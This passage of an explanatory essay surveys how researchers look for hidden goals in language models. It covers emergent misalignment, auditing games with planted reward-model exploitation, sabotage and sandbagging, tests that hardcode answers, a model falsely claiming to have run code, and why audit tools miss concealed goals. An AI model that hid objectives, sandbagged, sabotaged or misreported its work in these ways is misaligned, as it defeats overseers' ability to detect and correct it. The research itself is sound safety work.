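The limit constrains a goal that acts often and strongly. Suppose a model writes 500-token answers, and in each answer its goal changes one decisive token, such as "yes" or "no", by 10 nats. This adds 0.02 nats (10/500) to the per-token average. If D is 0.005 nats, the remainder can cause such a change in at most a quarter of the answers.

Current dictionaries seem to be far from this. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's splicing raised the average loss by about 0.6 nats even in the Llama-3-8B layer where it did the least damage. If D were similar, it would allow changes of 10 nats on 6% of tokens, or about 30 tokens in every answer.

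A weak bias is harder to rule out, even if it is always active. If a goal raises the probability that a model recommends one company's laptop from 50% to 60%, the divergence on that token is only 0.02 nats. If this happens once per answer, it adds 0.00004 nats to the average.

No current score comes close to ruling out a goal that acts on one token in a billion. D would have to be below 10⁻⁸, about 60 million times lower than 0.6, and dictionaries tend to miss rare features. Such a small average would also be hard to measure, because a test on a million tokens has a 0.1% chance of including an event that happens once in a billion tokens. Researchers would need about 3 billion tokens to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

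If the goal's trigger is absent from the test texts, for example because it is a date that has not arrived yet, D gives no limit. If the trigger is present but rarer than in real use, the limit loosens in proportion. With D at 0.001, at most one token in 10,000 can differ by 10 nats on the test texts. If the affected texts are 1,000 times as common in real use, as many as one token in 10 could differ that much there.

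When D is low, the spliced model makes nearly the same predictions as the original model on the test texts, so a goal that affects those predictions must work mostly through the dictionary's features. But the original model could still have a goal under a wrong label, such as the auditor feature labeled "formal tone", even if D is zero.

### How small a change can redirect a model

A goal might also take up very little of a network. The best evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after training models to write insecure code. Other researchers then built simpler model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw for study.

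Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, trained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on data such as subtly wrong medical advice. All of them became broadly misaligned. When asked open-ended questions, they made extremely sexist statements or argued that AI was superior to people. The researchers then subtracted the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the result is a vector of 5,120 numbers. Adding this vector to the model's activations was enough to produce the misaligned behavior. Removing the vector's direction from the activations of misaligned models made them behave well again, even when the vector came from a model trained on different data.

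A small change to the weights can have a similar effect. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. At rank 1, these are a single column and a single row. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, the adapter has 10,240 trained numbers instead of 26 million. That is less than a millionth of the parameters in a 14-billion-parameter model. Such an adapter can only measure how strongly one direction is present in its input and add another direction in proportion, much like a single feature of a transcoder.

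Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained one rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, following the setup of an earlier model organism. During training, they repeatedly asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another language model judge the answers. Misaligned answers soon became much more common. But the researchers saw no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, a standard test of how models respond to harmful requests, so someone who used only that test could have missed the change.

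The same group doubts other claims about emergent misalignment. In their first experiments, 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse the misalignment and keep further bad advice from bringing it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. Earlier work had also linked the start of misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction of the adapter's weights. Rao and colleagues saw this turn in the first round of training but not in later ones, so it is not a reliable warning sign.

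Other experiments vary the size and place of the change:

- *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025) describes misalignment from adapters in a single layer of a model with 32 billion parameters.
- *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025) compares ranks from 2 to 512 and finds the most misalignment at about 50, so the smallest change is not always the most harmful.
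- *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering with a vector built from a narrow task gave more coherent harmful answers than fine-tuning did, though the severity varied substantially between models.

Training may find a broad change more easily than a narrow one. Soligo's group had to penalize changes to a model's answers on other subjects to make it give bad medical advice but behave well otherwise. Mixing in good advice on those subjects did not work. For a weight change of the same size, the broad solution reduced the training loss more. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* also reports that experts surveyed in advance did not predict such broad effects from narrow training.

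These small vectors and adapters supply only part of the computation behind a misaligned model's behavior. The original model could presumably already write like a stereotypical villain, and the change made it do so. Soligo and colleagues describe the resulting misalignment as obvious and not deceptive. A secret plan pursued over many steps might take far more computation. But most of that computation, such as knowledge of people and skill at planning, could also serve ordinary tasks and be correctly labeled. The goal could then go unrecognized if the labels missed only the part that directs those abilities toward it.

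A small component can still be detectable. Rao and colleagues report that other researchers used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find a "toxic persona" feature that strongly predicted emergent misalignment.

The sizes above are parameter counts, not shares of activation variance. An adapter with few parameters can still change the activation a lot, and Rao's group used a large scaling factor to amplify theirs. If a vector of length s is added on a fraction p of tokens, independently of everything else, it contributes p(1 − p)s² to the variance. If the vector is a tenth as long as the activation's typical distance from its average and appears on half of all tokens, it makes up about 0.25% of the variance. A dictionary could therefore explain 99% of the variance and leave the vector out.

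Adding the same vector on every token does not change the variance. A dictionary trained on the altered model could include that vector in the constant b, so it would have no label and add nothing to the remainder.

### Proofs that assume the worst

A network can have a high average score and still fail on rare inputs. Researchers can instead assume that every unexplained part of the network does as much damage as possible, and then prove how well the network must still perform. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on 151 tiny transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are only 16.8 million possible sequences, so the researchers could run the models on all of them and compare each guaranteed accuracy with the true accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

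Each model has one attention head and no MLPs. The researchers found that the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number it attends to. They used this explanation to avoid checking every sequence. For example, they proved that if a model is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related sequences with four.

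| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat groups of small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify two of the matrices | 2 million | 61.0% |

Proofs that use more of the explanation need far less computation, but they guarantee less because the explanation is only approximately right. For example, it ignores a small part of the attention calculation that depends on the numbers' positions in the sequence. Deleting that part left the average accuracy almost unchanged, at 99.93%, so an ordinary ablation test would suggest it doesn't matter. But a proof that doesn't examine how such a part behaves must assume it always pushes toward the wrong answer.

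These assumptions also compound. When the researchers simplified several matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. The inequality that multiplies L by the reconstruction error can be loose for the same reason, since it assumes every error points in the most damaging direction.

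Even the 95.3% guarantee allows the model to fail on almost 790,000 sequences. Ruling out a goal that acts on only one of them would require the brute-force proof, which can't be done for a language model.

The method has been more useful for comparing explanations. When Gross and colleagues used the same type of proof on different models, the guarantee tended to be tighter for models that fitted the explanation better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge how accurate and simple an explanation is. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the original work, considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that a proof must cover every way parts of a network might interact, even incidentally, and that a lack of structure is hard to prove.

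### Estimating rare failures from the weights

ARC prefers to calculate a best guess by assuming that parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. For the models that pick the largest of four numbers, this gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees. Unlike a guarantee, such an estimate can be too optimistic.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains how this approach could deal with very rare failures. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, a catastrophe happens on one input in 10¹⁸, so testing random inputs would almost never reveal it. Someone who knew from the network's structure that the conditions were independent could estimate the probability of each one separately, using about 3 million inputs in total,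 and multiply the three probabilities.

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it does not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and its known structure suggests an average output of 0. It then outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would count only the tested inputs and stay at about 0.0001 until someone found structure that explained the rest.

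ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can match sampling for the same amount of computation, given a good enough explanation of the network's structure. An algorithm would use this explanation and no person would need to read it, so it needs no labels and could be as large and unreadable as the network.

The default assumption is a problem when the missing structure is an unrecognized goal, because an estimate that leaves out the goal will be wrong in the same way as a list of labels that leaves it out. ARC hopes to find the structure by following a network through training and recording each piece as it forms. ARC also wants to monitor training because someone could, in theory, plant a behavior that no feasible inspection of the finished weights would reveal.

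The clearest success so far is on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks made only of MLP layers, with random weights and random inputs. They estimate the average output without running any inputs through the network. Starting from the known distribution of the inputs, they calculate how each layer's weights change the average activations, the correlations between activations, and further statistics that describe departures from a bell curve. With four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of this method had a squared error roughly 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling for the same amount of computation.

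The same researchers estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold. With enough compute to run about 5,700 inputs, sampling is worse than guessing zero if the event is rarer than 1 in 5,700. Their method had a typical error below 30% for events 100 times as rare, or about 1 in 570,000, and it beat every alternative they tried until the events were almost as rare as 1 in 57 million.

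That improves on sampling, but it does not carry over to trained networks, whose weights are no longer random. Depth is also a problem, because in networks with eight hidden layers the most detailed versions of the method did worse than sampling. ARC's researchers had previously worked on rare outputs of small transformers. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk about that work, methods that used the models' internals beat naive sampling, but the team then moved to simpler networks. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve the estimates for random networks, calls the task "remarkably hard" for trained ones.

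In *Returning to ARC*, the organization's executive director writes that nobody can analyze how GPT-5.6 works well enough to predict how often it will solve simple math problems, so the only way to find out is to run it. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

### Counting the surprise that remains

ARC also has a test for whether an explanation is complete, called surprise accounting. It adds the number of coincidences the explanation relies on to how surprising the network's behavior still is to someone who accepts the explanation, with both measured in bits.

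ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight yes-or-no inputs and always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, the output on each of the 256 possible inputs is like a coin flip that came up TRUE, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Specifying that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each of the 256 results now carries only log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits of surprise.

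| Explanation | Cost of the explanation (bits) | Surprise left (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last pattern completes the explanation. The bottom half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the top half, so one of them must be TRUE. Someone who discovered this after testing only a few inputs would know that the untested inputs include no rare exception.

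Surprise accounting penalizes the flexible decoders that can inflate a concept-completeness score, because every number fitted to make an explanation work adds to the total surprise. ARC considers an explanation complete when its total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. That number is at most the number of bits the weights take up.

ARC has met this standard only for very small networks. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, includes networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. One with 10 parameters does this for sequences of two numbers and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC's explanation of it has a total surprise of about 40 bits, 22 of which come from two pairs of coefficients. The coefficients in each pair are equal to within about one part in 2,000. Training probably had to make them nearly equal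 to get such a low error rate, so ARC is fairly comfortable calling the explanation complete.

The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it has studied in depth has 432 and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden units compute. One computes the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. ARC used the same idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 units have too many connections for this kind of analysis, and the approximation errors grow as the units become more complex. Even with good descriptions of those five units, ARC cannot estimate the network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as it can by running the network.

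## Searches for planted goals with incomplete tools

ARC cannot yet explain a network with 432 parameters, so a complete explanation of a language model is a long way off. But finding out whether a model has a hidden goal may not require one. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which one team trains a secret goal or habit into a model and another team tries to identify it.

### The invented Oxford paper

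Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a separate network that scores their answers. A chatbot trained this way may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of being helpful. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately trained a model to do this for the auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later investigated a version of the model based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, describe two stages of training:

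1. The model learned from documents about an invented academic paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as liking chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as disliking advice to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to cater to 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

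Four human teams investigated the original model, and three found the objective. Some used interpretability tools well, but according to Fraser-Taliente's group, success in these earlier games depended on access to the training data.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) used language models instead. An agent that could chat with the audited model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, but running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Both rates may be too high, because Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent.

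These agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the invented paper, but failed with an SAE trained on text without those documents. Fraser-Taliente's group suspects that the first SAE worked mainly as a complicated way of searching for incriminating documents. Measuring the variance explained on ordinary text would probably not reveal this difference between the SAEs.

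### Finding the goal without the training data

In 2026, the same group tested whether an agent could find the objective without the training data. Using only generic text, they trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words and rebuilds them from the description. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the original game. To win, the agent had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented biases of reward models, not just list the habits.

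Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that agents with the natural language autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the unnecessary chocolate, and read descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned "known reward model biases". The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias in general, so an auditor who relied on the SAE could explain each habit separately and miss what connected them.

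Both halves of the autoencoder started as copies of the model under investigation, so they had already learned about the invented paper. This was a fair advantage, because an auditor of a real model could start from the same kind of copy. But the shared starting point makes it harder to tell how much of a description came from the activation and how much from what the verbalizer had already learned.

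The choice of layer also mattered. The researchers used a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model (the depth used for the three main autoencoders) often mentioned particular biases but never the general idea. An auditor without the earlier work might well have chosen the wrong layer.

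When agents had all the training data, the autoencoder still improved their success rate. But agents with only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents with all the data, and the autoencoder did not help them further. They searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents with all the data expected the problem to come from later training and searched there instead, which in this case hurt their success rate more than any gap in their tools did.

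The autoencoders in the paper explain 60% to 80% of the variance, so a tool can reveal a goal while leaving at least a fifth of the variance unexplained. Whether explaining more of the variance would help much is less clear. On nine test prompts, the descriptions generally mentioned reward-model bias more often as training continued and reconstruction improved. But mentions rose sharply about halfway through training and then fell back, for reasons the researchers don't understand.

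### How often other audits miss

One model with one objective is not enough to estimate how often audits fail. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One model subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback. The researchers planted each behavior with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess.

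An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each investigation, it made ten guesses and won if any of them was right. This rule is generous, since the agent could win even with nine wrong guesses.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Results of an automated series of test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |
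| A helper that writes many possible openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A helper that gives the model many texts to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |

The two best tools in this table don't use the model's activations, so they explain none of the variance. They still find more than half of the planted behaviors, which means finding a goal doesn't require a list of features, even an incomplete one.

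SAEs gave little benefit overall, though they helped with one behavior, skepticism about AI regulation. On one of the models with this behavior, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features pointed to AI governance. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15. For a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to test cases, the SAE showed a feature for the format of programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of following up on this feature, so a more complete dictionary would not have prevented the failure.

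The agents' success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Agents succeeded 51.3% of the time, averaged across tools, on models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The average was 22.2% on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. On the models with the stronger training, agents did slightly worse with tools that used activations than with chat alone.

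Auditors can also wrongly flag innocent models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they did worse on a test than they could have. The other three had harmless but distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After up to 160 hours of work, the auditors had identified one sandbagger, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three innocent models.

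When the auditors could also train the models, they caught the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on a single worked example from the test restored a sandbagger's full performance. But similar training sometimes improved the innocent models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The researchers tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew the answers. SAEs showed some promise, but there was no strong evidence that the auditors would have won the game with them.

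In contrast, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit at Anthropic that correctly classified all five models. Three were versions of Claude trained to sabotage the company's work, and two were benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model, and a researcher identified all three saboteurs within two hours. The agent's report and average scores revealed only one. Averaging hid the incriminating conversations with the other two, much as an average loss hides a rare change in behavior. The test was fairly easy, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide. In one conversation, a saboteur wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

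### After a search that finds nothing

The success rates make it possible to calculate how much reassurance a failed search should give. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model has a hidden goal, and let m be the miss rate, the probability that the search overlooks such a goal. If the search never accuses an innocent model, the probability that a goal is present after the search finds nothing is

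p × m / (p × m + 1 − p).

The next table starts from p = 10%, chosen only for illustration, and assumes that the search would find the model's goal as often as it found the planted ones.

| Search | Miss rate | Probability of a goal after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent in the 2025 reward-model game | 87% | 8.8% |
| Agent with a natural language autoencoder and no training data, at best | 85% | 8.6% |
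| Average tool on the hardest AuditBench models | 77.8% | 8.0% |
| Chat alone on AuditBench | 64.5% | 6.7% |
| Many combined agents in the 2025 game | 58% | 6.1% |
| Best tool on AuditBench | 42% | 4.5% |

Even the best of these searches only cuts the probability by about half. To reduce it from 10% to 1%, a search would have to find 91% of comparable goals. Auditors can't do this calculation without knowing the miss rate, however much of the variance their tools explain.

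Repeating a search helps less than it would if failures were independent, because they tend to come from the same blind spots. With independent failures, an agent that succeeds 13% of the time would fail all of 30 attempts only 1.5% of the time. With chat alone, the AuditBench agent found a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but its habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17 of 64. None of the tools that used activations helped with the model that praised only Anthropic researchers. A tool that made the model write users' messages instead of its own answers revealed the behavior, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic.

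A new kind of test could reduce this dependence on finding the right question. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions said that nobody would review their answers. One, for example, left out obvious dangers when giving advice. Ten standard attacks could not distinguish these models from five well-behaved controls. The researchers then trained each model and its control on blatant examples of the bad behavior, allowing only 5% of the trainable parameters to change. Each model that already had the behavior then showed it more strongly than its control. If too many parameters can change, the control also learns the behavior easily, and the difference disappears.

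The method needs examples of the behavior, so the auditor has to guess roughly what the behavior is but does not need to know what triggers it. Kane's group have not established how often the method misses a behavior or wrongly detects one, so a negative result can't yet be used in the calculation above.

### How far planted goals resemble learned ones

The miss rates are useful only if planted goals are about as hard to find as the goals that training might produce by accident. Planted goals could plausibly be either easier or harder to find.

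Planted goals may be easier to find because researchers add them in a short, narrow round of training. Sheshadri's group cites evidence that such training changes a small and interpretable part of a model's activity, while a goal that develops throughout training could be more diffuse. In the reward-model game, the model had also learned from documents that described reward-model biases in plain English, and the autoencoder's descriptions used the same words. A goal that no document describes might be harder to put into words, even if it is just as active.

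Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a goal that developed by accident. Researchers rewarded an agent in a video game for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. No training document told it to run right, and its behavior looked correct as long as the coin stayed in its usual place.

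Some planted behaviors are probably harder to find than accidental ones. Taylor's group let one team train sandbagging directly into the models and choose it to defeat the auditors. A model that developed the same behavior on its own might have to reason about when to underperform, and auditors could read that reasoning. But it might adapt to their attempts to expose it, which would make it harder to catch.

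Some evidence comes from behavior that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Natural language autoencoders suggested that the model was treating slight clues as strong evidence that the user's first language was not English. This led Fraser-Taliente's group to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The autoencoders helped explain the fault even though their reconstructions were imperfect, but the fault itself was already obvious.

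Kane's group also tested their method on behavior that no one had planted. A version of Qwen3.6 sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but only on prompts that are hard to find. After training with 5% of the adjustable parameters, it made such claims 64% as strongly as after full training. For two behaviors that an extensive search had not found in the model, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, the figure was 0%. These results are encouraging, but the researchers already knew which behavior to expect, and a habit of inventing results is simpler than a goal that directs many kinds of behavior.

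### What interpretability could certify

People who work on these tools disagree about how reliable they can become. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the most optimistic of those discussed here. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he hopes for a kind of brain scan for models that would be very likely to find a wide range of problems, including deception and power-seeking. He wants this mainly because a deceptive model's behavior can't be trusted, and he compares asking a model about its intentions to asking people whether they are terrorists. In 2025 he expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed for it to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

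Amodei thinks the search can be useful before it is complete, because every advance makes more problems detectable. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, those features would cover about 3% of the concepts, and less without the many features that were never active.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current research will not produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems, whether by examining their internals or by testing their behavior. Interpretability methods make errors, researchers have no true answers to check the results against, and it is hard to prove that deception is absent. A sufficiently intelligent system could also get around behavioral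 tests, so Nanda recommends combining methods, with interpretability as one layer of defense. By December 2025, his team had moved away from trying to understand models completely. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) favors work that researchers can test on today's models and connect to a specific safety aim.

Amodei, like Nanda, wants to combine scans of a model's internals with other methods, so their positions are closer than their titles suggest. They differ on how reliable the scans can become. Results from the auditing games so far support Nanda's caution. Tools that use activations found goals that chat alone had missed, but their success rates are far too low to certify a model as safe, and they often did worse on models that had been better trained to hide their goals.

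In a position paper, Peng and colleagues defend SAEs for a narrower purpose, which is to suggest concepts that nobody had thought of. A classifier can't do this because it needs a concept to look for. Peng and colleagues accept that simpler methods often do better when someone already knows the concept. Across 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, a classifier using SAE features did not beat one using the original activations. This is not surprising, since an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation.

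This is a good argument for using SAEs to look for unrecognized goals. An SAE could suggest a possible behavior, and a method like the one from Kane's group could test whether the model has it. But this approach would not help with a goal that the SAE never suggests.

Amodei's essay doesn't specify how much of a model a brain scan would have to explain. He argues against legally requiring such scans now, because it isn't yet clear what companies should be required to do. Instead, he wants companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release.
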